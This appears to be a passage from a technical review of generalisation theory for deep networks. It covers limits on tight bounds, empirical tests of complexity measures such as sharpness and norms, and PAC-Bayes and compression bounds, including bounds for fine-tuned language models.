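This figure leaves out the correction factor. The result is sharp in the limit but not for ordinary sample sizes. The general theorem bounds the constant in the correction by 66. At that value, with one high-variance direction and a 5 per cent failure probability, the theorem applies only from about 32,500 examples, and the correction falls to 10 per cent only at 3.2 million.

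The same method covers other norms. For the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights, Koehler and colleagues showed that the error can approach the optimum, but their proof requires the number of features to grow faster than exponentially in $n$. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) proves a risk bound for minimum-norm interpolators under more general norms, input distributions and targets. These results are still for linear models, and in 2021 Koehler and colleagues described applying their approach to deep networks as a challenge.

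### Bounds that use only the trained model

Even without uniform convergence, a bound can fail because it uses too little information. Bartlett and Long consider bounds on the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk that depend only on the trained model, the number of examples and the confidence level. They require such a bound to hold for a broad set of distributions and to worsen by at most a constant factor when the sample grows by up to a factor of 2.

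Bartlett and Long prove that for every such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the excess risk falls like $1/\sqrt n$, but for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

Their proof compares two sources of data. The first produces a new input every time, and overfitting is benign. The second draws a finite list of inputs, with length proportional to $n$, and then samples from that list with fresh label noise, so inputs repeat. Merging the repeats and averaging their labels gives the two samples the same distribution. Since the interpolator depends only on the merged sample, the source of the data cannot be identified from the trained model.

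If the sample from the source with repeats is as large as the list, about 37 per cent of the inputs appear in the sample exactly once. The model has memorised a single noisy label for each of these, so its expected squared error on them is $2\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$, and its excess risk is at least $0.37\,\sigma^2$ on average. A bound that holds for this source must also be large for the other source, where the true excess risk is tiny.

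This is consistent with the sharp bounds for interpolators. Koehler and colleagues observe that the excluded bounds can use neither the noise level nor the fact that the training error is zero. Their theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't cover inputs drawn from a finite list.

### When no bound can be uniformly tight

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proves a broader result, which also covers bounds that use the training sample. It concerns bounds of the form $\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)+C(f,S)$, where $C$ can be any function of the trained classifier $f$ and the sample $S$. Such a bound is uniformly tight if, for every learner and every distribution that some function in the class labels perfectly, the bound exceeds the true error by at most a small $\varepsilon$ with high probability.

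Let the class have VC dimension $D$, and let the sample have at most $D/2$ examples. Take $D$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and choose the true labelling at random. Suppose one learner happens to be biased towards the true labelling and returns that labelling whenever it fits the sample, so its true error is 0. Another learner returns a random function that fits the sample. It has seen at most half the inputs and guesses the labels of the rest, so its true error is about a quarter or more.

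The sample and the returned function have the same joint distribution in both cases. An estimate computed only from this pair therefore has the same distribution for both learners, and for one of them it is typically wrong by at least $1/8$. In one of the two groups, the estimate is this far off for roughly half of the learner-distribution combinations.

The inputs can be ordinary data, such as a fixed set of natural images. The sample can be half as large as the set, and no assumption is needed about how the images relate to their labels.

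A margin bound, for example, can be loose even when the learner makes no errors. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and a flat boundary separates the classes. A learner biased towards the correct boundary has zero error, but some training points lie very close to that boundary, so the smallest margin is near zero and a bound based on it is large.

Gastpar and colleagues believe that their theorem applies to bounds based on spectral, Frobenius and path norms, to fixed-prior PAC-Bayes bounds, and to some compression bounds, although they acknowledge that others disagree. The theorem shows that a bound which holds for every learner and distribution must be loose on many of them, but it does not show that any of the bounds above is loose for a particular network and dataset.

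### Letting the bound use the algorithm

A bound can also take the training algorithm into account. Arora and colleagues' bound, for example, covers only gradient descent on very wide networks. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain subsets of a rich class, no such bound for it can be tight for every distribution.

Their example uses parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in a chosen subset of the $d$ input bits is odd. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the true function is a parity, a learner that returns a parity has a true error of either 0 or 0.5. With fewer than $d$ examples, several parities always fit the sample. A learner designed to favour some of them has zero error when the true function is one of those. Otherwise, it can fit the sample equally well and be wrong on half of all inputs. We cannot tell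 which case applies from the sample and a full description of the algorithm.

For learners with a suitable linear preference, every estimate of the true error is wrong by at least 0.25 with probability at least 14 per cent on some parities. In a version with 11 labels, the estimate is wrong by about 0.45 with probability above 40 per cent, so it is little better than flipping a coin. Large networks can represent parities, and Gastpar and colleagues cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent on some specially designed networks can learn a suitable subset of them.

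Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to obtain tight bounds for overparameterised models. A theorem can name the distributions for which it is meant to be tight, or it can assume something about the algorithm that prevents it from learning such subsets. Koehler and colleagues' result takes the first approach, assuming Gaussian inputs and a linear target. Some information-theoretic bounds depend on both the algorithm and the distribution and can be tight, but according to Gastpar and colleagues they do not show which properties made learning succeed, so they offer little more than a validation set.

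### Stability as an alternative

Nagarajan and Kolter suggest algorithmic stability as one way to avoid uniform convergence. The strictest version, uniform stability, limits the change in loss to $\beta$ for every training sample and every test point. The bound on the average generalisation gap is simple, but high-probability bounds took longer to sharpen. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026) traces this work from a 2002 bound by Bousquet and Elisseeff.

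For losses between 0 and 1 and a failure probability of $e^{-p}$, *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) establishes that the largest possible gap is of order

$$\min\{1,\;\beta p+\sqrt{p/n}\},$$

with matching upper and lower bounds. For $\beta=0.01$, 10,000 examples and $p=3$, this is about 0.05 without constants. The 2002 bound has a term of order $\beta\sqrt{np}$, which is about 1.7.

Uniform stability is too strong a condition for networks that can fit any labels. If we change the label of one training example and retrain, the network fits the new label, so its error on the original example rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ must be 1. Average versions of stability, such as the one Taheri and colleagues use, avoid this problem because they only require small changes on typical samples, so they depend on the distribution.

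*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (February 2026) noted that there was still no sharp theorem separating the cases where stability explains good generalisation from those where it cannot.

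## How well do complexity measures track test error in experiments?

A bound of 1,000 on an error rate guarantees nothing, but the formula behind it may still rank networks correctly by test error. If the formula gives 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 for three networks whose test errors are 5, 8 and 12 per cent, someone could use it to choose between them, and multiplying it by a positive constant would not change the order. Researchers who compare formulas by how well they rank networks call them complexity measures, and also include quantities that are not derived from any theorem.

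Papers that propose a bound usually test it on a narrow set of networks. Bartlett and colleagues compared true labels with random ones, Arora and colleagues randomised part of the labels, and Lei and Xie varied the width. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warn against both kinds of test. Random labels create an artificial dataset, so a measure that distinguishes them from true labels may not rank ordinary networks correctly. If only the width changes, it may affect both the measure and the test error without any direct link between them.

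### Scoring a ranking

Jiang and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. For every pair of trained networks, they check whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in agreement}-\text{pairs in disagreement}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one $-1$. If there are no ties, a measure with $\tau=0.4$ orders 70 per cent of the pairs correctly.

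A measure can score well on $\tau$ just by detecting depth. In their collection, deeper networks had smaller gaps, so a measure that detected depth and guessed between networks of the same depth would have $\tau=0.362$. They therefore also compute $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as the batch size). They average the results over the groups and then over the hyperparameters to get $\Psi$, which is only 0.11 for the depth measure.

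Many networks have nearly equal generalisation gaps, so even an excellent measure scores well below 1. For example, a measure equal to the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has $\tau=0.714$ and $\Psi=0.487$.

Jiang and colleagues also test for conditional independence. They ask how much knowing which of two networks has the higher complexity measure helps predict which has the larger generalisation gap, once the values of up to two hyperparameters are known. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is the lowest value over all choices of those hyperparameters. It doesn't show whether the relationship is positive or negative.

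### Ten thousand convolutional networks

"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" reports experiments on small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. This gives $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. Five repetitions and a further set on SVHN brought the total above 10,000 trained networks.

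Training stopped when each network's cross-entropy loss on the training data reached about 0.01, so that a measure could not succeed merely by reflecting how far training had progressed. The experiments used no data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), because networks trained with it often could not reach this loss.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for 11 of more than 40 measures.

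| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound, relative to initial weights | −0.576 | −0.508 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | −0.297 | 0.117 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, relative to zero | 0.293 | 0.360 |
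| Worst-case sharpness bound, relative to zero | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| True gap plus noise, for comparison | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral-norm bound, which resembles Bartlett and colleagues' margin bound, ranked about 79 per cent of the pairs in the wrong order. Its correlation with the generalisation gap had the wrong sign for all seven hyperparameters. Higher dropout and learning rates generally reduced the gap but increased the spectral norms.

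Distance from initialisation had the same problem, scoring $-0.833$ when only dropout changed and $-0.718$ when only the learning rate changed. The correlation stayed negative among networks trained without weight decay, which might have explained this by pulling the weights towards zero and so away from their starting values. The score was also negative, at $-0.166$, when only the width changed, although Neyshabur and colleagues had found that the distance falls with width in two-layer networks.

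The product of Frobenius norms, which appears in Golowich and colleagues' bound, scored $-0.909$ when only depth changed, because deeper networks multiply more norms but had smaller generalisation gaps. Replacing the product with the depth times the geometric mean of the squared norms changes this score to 0.913 and raises the overall $\tau$ from $-0.297$ to 0.418. Both formulas rank networks of the same depth identically, so the difference comes entirely from how they rank networks of different depths.

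The best measure in the study was a form of sharpness, which describes how easily a change in the weights damages the network's fit to the training data. Jiang and colleagues search for the largest change, in the worst direction they can find, that keeps the training error at or below 10 per cent, and use the inverse of its size as the measure. In the best version, the permitted change to each weight is proportional to that weight's magnitude. This version scored positively for every hyperparameter and had a higher $\Psi$ than the noisy true gap. On SVHN it had $\tau=0.568$ and $\Psi=0.517$.

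The full bounds that contain this quantity ranked networks poorly, with $\Psi = -0.059$ for the version relative to zero and $\Psi = -0.541$ for the version relative to the initial weights. The successful measure is only one term of a theorem, so its success is not evidence that the other terms are right.

The evidence on margins is weak and inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues define a network's margin as the 10th percentile of the margins of its training examples, because the minimum is too sensitive to single images. Their main text reports a small positive correlation between the inverse margin and the generalisation gap, as theory predicts, but the appendix gives the same figures with opposite signs. The path norm's score for dropout also differs, at 0.270 in the main text and $-0.190$ in the appendix.

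On the independence test, the spectral-norm bound scored 0.056, about the same as the scaled sharpness measure (0.054), because a consistently reversed ranking also counts as informative. The true generalisation gap with noise added scored 0.164. Most of the information in the spectral norms came from their relationship with depth.

### Failures that averages hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should make reasonable predictions across its whole intended range, so its worst failure matters more than its mean score. They trained 10 networks for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN).

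An environment in their analysis is a pair of combinations that differ in a single setting, for example three blocks of layers against four. Comparing all networks from one combination with all those from the other gives 100 pairs. The sign-error is the share of these pairs in which the measure and the generalisation gap disagree about the order:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[1-\operatorname{sign}(G'-G)\operatorname{sign}(C'-C)\big],$$

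where $G$ and $G'$ are the two networks' gaps and $C$ and $C'$ are their values on the measure. A coin flip scores 0.5. The robust sign-error is the largest value over all environments.

They also discard comparisons whose outcome could be due to random variation in the test set. With 10,000 test images, this removes every pair whose gaps differ by less than about 2 percentage points.

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each predicted the wrong order every time in at least one environment. This criterion is severe, since one bad environment among thousands is enough to fail it. It is mainly useful for showing where the measures fail.

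Most measures tracked test error well when the size of the training set changed. The exceptions included products of Frobenius norms, which sometimes grew with more training data, mainly in shallow and narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had reported similar growth in norm-based bounds.

The effect of depth on test error was much harder to predict. Most measures failed in most environments, although a few based on PAC-Bayes analysis did better in some. One of these, which uses perturbations scaled to the weights, ranked networks well when depth rose from three blocks to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

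Changing the width affected test error so little that only 328 of 4,000 environments passed the noise filter, and every measure had a worst case close to 1 in those environments. When the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did better than the others.

Some of Jiang and colleagues' conclusions held up in this test. On average, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures of flatness (low sharpness) again did well, and spectral norms did badly. For changes in depth on CIFAR-10, however, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than a coin flip on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several. The two studies used different ranges of settings, and most of the earlier networks used dropout, while the later ones did not.

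Dziugaite and colleagues also fitted one straight line per measure across all settings to predict the size of the test error. In the worst case, many measures predicted it better than a constant did, and the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures were among the best. So a measure can help predict the error even if it ranks some networks in the wrong order.

### Margins and the 2020 competition

Before the large study, Jiang and other colleagues had predicted the generalisation gap from the whole distribution of margins at several hidden layers, instead of a single margin at the output. Their method fits its coefficients to a collection of trained networks whose test errors are already known. The networks in that collection did not vary in depth.

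Members of both research groups then organised Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a competition at NeurIPS 2020. Entrants submitted code that computed one number from a trained network and its training data. The organisers ran this code on collections of networks that the entrants could not see, and scored it with a version of the independence test.

Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma won by combining a measure of how tightly each class's hidden activations cluster, relative to the distance between classes, with a measure of how well the network classifies blends of two training images with the same label. Neither measure comes from a norm-based bound.

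Later work on the competition's networks made margins more predictive by measuring them differently. Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport*, divide the margins by a measure of how much the hidden activations vary between random subsets of the training data, and derive bounds from the normalised margins. Mouton and colleagues (2023), in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, found that the distance from an image to the decision boundary is generally a poor predictor of generalisation, but becomes a good one when they search for the boundary only along directions in which the training images vary a lot. Both results suggest that margins are informative only when measured relative to the geometry of the data.

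### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests support the verdict against spectral norms and qualify the favourable ones on path norms and sharpness.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, check whether complexity measures stay stable when test error does. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near $10^{-1}$ and showed no consistent trend. With Adam's learning rate reduced tenfold, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude with more data. Test error barely differed between the three settings.

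The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example, and under Adam it rose from about $10^{-2}$ to 1. A PAC-Bayes measure that had done well in earlier studies was much less sensitive to the optimiser. But it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is far harder than the other two.

Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser can change the function that the network learns. But they criticise measures that change by orders of magnitude while the predictions stay essentially the same.

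Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated both scoring methods on CIFAR-10 and on versions with corrupted or perturbed images. Sharpness was the most consistent family across the clean and altered images. Changes in the learning rate remained difficult to rank, with many measures at or below chance, while changes in weight decay were easier.

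They also used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets, aiming for the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on altered images. They scored each choice from 0 for the best available network to 1 for the worst. The leading sharpness measure averaged 0.132, compared with 0.178 for accuracy on held-out clean images and 0.394 for a random choice. The 95 per cent intervals for sharpness and held-out accuracy overlap, so the experiment does not establish that sharpness is the better guide. All the networks were convolutional.

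*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each measure, used alone, ordered wrongly. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and the transformers were trained on CIFAR-100.

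| Measure | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, no normalisation | Transformer | Transformer, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, tiny perturbations | 55.4% | 63.4% | 84.8% | 39.4% |
| Sharpness, large perturbations | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.6% | 32.0% |
| Norm of all the weights | 14.0% | 36.4% | 13.0% | 54.0% |
| Path norm | 8.3% | 39.1% | not computed | not computed |
| Product of spectral norms | 48.7% | 46.2% | not computed | not computed |
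| Norm of the outputs | 25.7% | 16.2% | 12.0% | 17.2% |

Spectral norms were again close to chance. The path norm tracked test error very well for the ordinary ResNet-18 but poorly without normalisation. Sharpness tracked it only when the perturbations were large. The usual definition of sharpness, the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, ranked 85 per cent of the transformer pairs in the wrong order. Cheng and colleagues did not test the path and spectral norms, the main norm-based measures, on transformers because neither extends naturally to that architecture.

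Combining sharpness with a second measure reduced the error rate. Cheng and colleagues consider only pairs in which one network is lower on both measures, and count how often that network has the larger generalisation gap. For a VGG-13, sharpness at large perturbations ordered 21.2 per cent of pairs wrongly and the output norm 24.1 per cent, but where the two agreed, they ordered only 2.8 per cent wrongly. Part of this improvement comes from dropping the pairs on which the measures disagree. If their mistakes were independent, two measures with these error rates would be wrong on about 8 per cent of the pairs on which they agree. For a wide residual network without normalisation, the best combination was still wrong on 27.7 per cent.

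The output norm's good results may not carry over to test error, because Cheng and colleagues define the generalisation gap by cross-entropy loss, not error rate. A network that has fitted its training data incurs a larger loss on each mistake if its outputs are larger, even if it makes no more mistakes.

Other recent papers report high correlations for new measures. *Flatness After All?* (2025) obtains $\tau=0.84$ with a smoothed count of the directions in which the loss curves strongly, though the measure performs worse as overfitting increases. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a stronger correlation than other sharpness measures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) finds that a classical statistical criterion tracks the gap well when a network has many parameters per example and is close to the kernel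 regime. It also finds a negative correlation for three of four small networks trained on a reduced MNIST. High scores on a single collection of networks therefore call for caution, since whether a measure appears to work can depend on the range of networks tested.

### What a correlation can show

A good ranking shows that a measure is informative about generalisation within the range of networks tested, but not that lowering the measure would lower the test error. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, which picks the shortest weight vector that classifies all training examples with a margin of at least 1. The length of this vector appears in a valid bound and can follow the error closely. But multiplying the weights by 10 after training lengthens the vector without changing any prediction, so the length reflects how the algorithm responded to the data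 and cannot itself cause the error.

Zhang and Louis apply the same idea to networks with normalisation layers, whose predictions do not depend on the scale of certain weights. They prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces the same function at every step as training with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay, though the weights can differ in size by orders of magnitude. Any measure that depends on the raw size of those weights therefore has different values for identical predictors.

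A quantity can also be useful in training a particular network without ranking many trained networks well. Penalising the squared weights (weight decay) often improves test accuracy, yet the norm of the weights had a $\tau$ of only 0.073 in Jiang and colleagues' study. Cheng and colleagues distinguish these two roles and test only how well a quantity ranks trained networks.

A bound can hold for every network and still rank them poorly, because it can be much looser for some than for others. Jiang and colleagues' results count against the spectral-norm bound as an explanation of why one network does better than another, but they do not cast doubt on its proof.

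Prediction alone is also a weak standard for an explanation, since held-out error estimates performance accurately but does not explain it. Dziugaite and colleagues look for theories between held-out error and the VC dimension. Their experiments changed hyperparameters but did not intervene directly on the course of training. They suggest intervening on the path the weights take, which could help separate the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions from the other effects of changing a hyperparameter.

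## What do bounds below one achieve, and at what price?

Norm-based bounds rarely fall below 1. Lei and Xie's does on two easy tasks, but it is still loose. Researchers have obtained much smaller values from PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, usually by altering the network until the complexity term is small.

### The PAC-Bayes inequality

To obtain a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorist fixes a distribution $P$ over networks, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training may then produce any other distribution $Q$, called the posterior. David McAllester proved the original result in the late 1990s. In a later form, which *Bound to Disagree* restates, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $Q$ at once,

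$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,\mathrm{err}(f)\le\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\,\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the average true error of networks drawn from $Q$. The average training error on the right is easy to estimate by sampling networks from $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln\big(Q(f)/P(f)\big)$ over draws from $Q$. It is zero if $Q=P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on networks that are unlikely under $P$.

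If $P$ spreads its probability equally over $N$ functions and $Q$ picks out one of them, the divergence is $\ln N$, and the formula is close to the union bound for a finite class. Making $Q$ more random lowers the divergence. Suppose $P$ draws a weight uniformly between $-1$ and $1$. The divergence is $\ln 100\approx4.6$ if $Q$ draws that weight uniformly from an interval of length 0.02 within this range, and 2.3 if the interval has length 0.2. A network that still works when its weights are noisy therefore has a smaller bound, which is why PAC-Bayes analysis and flatness so often appear together.

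### The first useful values

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy (2017) minimised the bound directly. They centred a Gaussian $P$ on the random initial weights and trained an ordinary network to find a starting point for $Q$. They then gave every weight its own noise level and ran gradient descent on the bound, adjusting both the centre of $Q$ and the noise levels. The task was to tell the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images.

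With one hidden layer of 600 units, or about 471,000 weights, the ordinary network had a test error of 1.8 per cent. Networks drawn from $Q$ averaged 3.4 per cent, and the bound was 16.1 per cent. The divergence was 5,144, about 0.01 per weight, so $Q$ and $P$ are almost the same for a typical weight. The square-root formula would give a bound of about 24 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter version, which takes into account that error rates near zero vary less from sample to sample.

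For a network trained on random labels, the same procedure gave a vacuous bound of 1.35, as it should. But the bound grew with network size, reaching 22.3 per cent with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, while the error of the networks with randomly drawn weights stayed at about 3.5 per cent.

### Rescaled weights

In ReLU networks, the divergence can differ greatly between weights that compute the same function. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single hidden unit, $f(x)=w_2\max(0,w_1x)$. Let both weights be 1, let $P$ be a standard Gaussian, and let $Q$ add noise to each weight in proportion to its size. The divergence is then 1. Multiplying $w_1$ by 100 and dividing $w_2$ by 100 leaves the function unchanged but raises the divergence to about 10,000. On 55,000 examples, this increases the complexity term from 0.01 to 0.30.

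They prove that the inequality still holds if one compares $Q$ and $P$ in a representation that this rescaling does not change, such as the products of weights along each path through the network. The divergence in that representation is never larger than the ordinary one, but computing it is intractable in general, even for Gaussian distributions. They therefore use an algorithm that provably finds the rescaling of the hidden units that gives the smallest ordinary divergence.

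In tests on fully connected networks for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the divergence typically shrank by a factor of about four and the bound by a factor of about two, which brought some bounds below 1. This removes the part of the divergence that comes from an arbitrary choice of how to write down the weights, but the rest is still large for big networks.

### Short descriptions

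A prior can also be a code. Suppose a fixed decoder turns strings of bits into networks, and $P$ gives a network with a description of $|f|$ bits a probability of about $2^{-|f|}$. Let $Q$ be a single network. The divergence is then about $|f|\ln2$, and the guarantee covers that one network without any randomness:

$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{|f|\ln2+2\ln|f|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

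The term $2\ln|f|$ accounts for the bits that encode the description's length. The bound is vacuous once the description exceeds about 2.9 bits per training example. With 60,000 examples, the complexity term falls to 0.1 only if the whole network can be described in about 1,700 bits, or roughly 210 characters of text.

In 2018, Arora, Ge and colleagues derived a bound by counting the parameters of a compressed network, but it was still vacuous. Wenda Zhou, Victor Veitch and colleagues (2019) pruned and rounded the weights, then counted the bits needed to describe the network. Their bound on the error was 46 per cent for a small convolutional network on MNIST and 96.5 per cent for a MobileNet on ImageNet, where random guessing has an error of 99.9 per cent. Ordinary versions of these networks have errors of about 1 and 30 per cent.

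Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues (2022) shortened the description by training only a small set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the weights. Their error bounds were 11.6 per cent on MNIST, 58.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 93.5 per cent on ImageNet. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1 per cent. Pretrained weights don't count towards the description, provided that they don't depend on the CIFAR-10 data.

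In 2024 Lotfi and other colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model, and obtained an upper bound of 96.4 per cent on its error in predicting the next word fragment. This bound is barely informative, because random guessing among some 50,000 fragments is almost always wrong.

### Fine-tuned language models

The tightest recent bounds for language models come from fine-tuning, where the base model is part of the decoder and only the change to it needs describing. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights, on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million training tasks in each.

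They first trained a "teacher" with LoRA, a standard method that freezes the base model and trains a small addition to it, called an adaptor. Then they trained a "student" to imitate the teacher, using a far smaller adaptor with 16 numbers for each adapted weight matrix, and rounded each number to one of five values. The bound depends only on the final model, so the teacher's size doesn't affect it. On average the student's adaptor was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the students kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

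In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to label a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. They used four datasets of 792 to 300,567 examples. On the largest dataset, ordinary LoRA adaptors took 0.8 to 28 million bits to describe, and the bound on the error was 100 per cent. With a heavily compressed adaptor, the bounds were 16.9 to 22.6 per cent, and the test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than with LoRA.

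Their smallest adaptor for an 8-billion-weight model takes 80 bits. With 300,567 examples, the bound is only about one percentage point above the training error. With 792 examples, a training error of 10 per cent gives a bound of about 27 per cent.

The same approach works for prompts, the instructions given to a fixed model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, so uninformative priors can make bounds vacuous on small samples. For example, a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a divergence of about 230 under a uniform prior, which adds 0.34 to the error bound on 1,000 examples. A better prior that makes each token a one-in-50 choice reduces this to 0.20.

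### A bound for unmodified networks

All these guarantees cover a randomised, compressed or specially fine-tuned model. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, present a bound for networks exactly as training left them. They divide the space of examples into $K$ regions and count the number $n_i$ of training examples in each. For error rates, their computable bound (Theorem 2) is

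$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)+\sqrt{\hat u\,\alpha\ln\gamma}+\frac{(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\ln(4K/\delta)}}{n}\sum_{i}\sqrt{n_i}+\frac{4\,T\ln(4K/\delta)}{n},$$

$$\hat u=\frac{\gamma}{2n}+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^K\Big(\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)^2+\gamma^2\sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{2K}\delta},$$

where $T$ is the number of regions that contain any training examples, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma\ge1$ are constants chosen in advance. The stated confidence is $1-\gamma^{-\alpha}-\delta$. Than and Phan assume independent examples, a bounded loss, and regions chosen without reference to the network or the training set.

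They applied it to 30 image classifiers trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, with $K=200$ and 95 per cent confidence. The table gives results for four of them, with the regions placed at random.

| Network | Weights | Training error | Test error | Bound | Bound minus training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 133 million | 18.46% | 30.07% | 55.11% | 36.65 |
| ResNet50 V1 | 26 million | 13.12% | 23.87% | 49.77% | 36.65 |
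| RegNet Y 128GF, fine-tuned | 645 million | 5.57% | 11.77% | 42.22% | 36.65 |
| ViT L 16 V1 | 304 million | 3.47% | 20.34% | 40.12% | 36.65 |

The last column is constant because only the training error in the formula depends on the network. The complexity term depends on how the images are spread over the regions. It would be 25.9 points if they were spread evenly, and it was 26.5 with regions built by clustering ImageNet's validation images. The bound therefore ranks networks exactly as their training errors do, and it puts the ViT ahead of the RegNet although the ViT makes far more mistakes on test images. Than and Phan report that the bound and the training error both correlate with test error at 0.79.

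A fixed addition of this kind fails on the random-label experiment. The images fall into the same regions whatever their labels, so the addition stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of random ImageNet labels, so its bound would be about 41 per cent, but its true error was 99.9 per cent.

The theorem is stated for networks that may depend on the training set, but the proof fails for them. It conditions on the trained network and then treats the training examples in each region as independent draws. That step is valid only for a network chosen without using those examples. For such a network, Hoeffding's inequality adds only 0.12 points to the error measured on 1.28 million examples, so the regions are unnecessary.

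Than and Phan also derive a quantity, Align, from a more general version of the theorem, and find a correlation of 0.986 between it and test error across six networks. This is less impressive than it looks, because they compute Align from ImageNet's validation images by weighting the error in each region by $\sqrt{n_i/n}$. Weighting the same errors by $n_i/n$ gives the validation error.

### Certifying a network through a substitute

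*Bound to Disagree* describes a valid way to bound the error of an unmodified network. The method trains a second network, the surrogate, that has a good bound of its own, and measures how often the two networks give different answers on fresh unlabelled examples. Their error rates cannot differ by more than the rate of disagreement, because one network can be right and the other wrong only where their answers differ.

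The table shows the resulting bounds, at 99 per cent confidence, for a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The partition bound is Than and Phan's. This test used far fewer examples than ImageNet contains.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the network | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Norm-based bound | $3\times10^8$% | $4\times10^{21}$% |
| Partition bound | 86.6% | 90.6% |
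| Surrogate with a compression bound | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |

The simplest method gives the best result in both columns. It trains the surrogate on a random subset of the training data and tests it on the rest, which is an ordinary held-out test.

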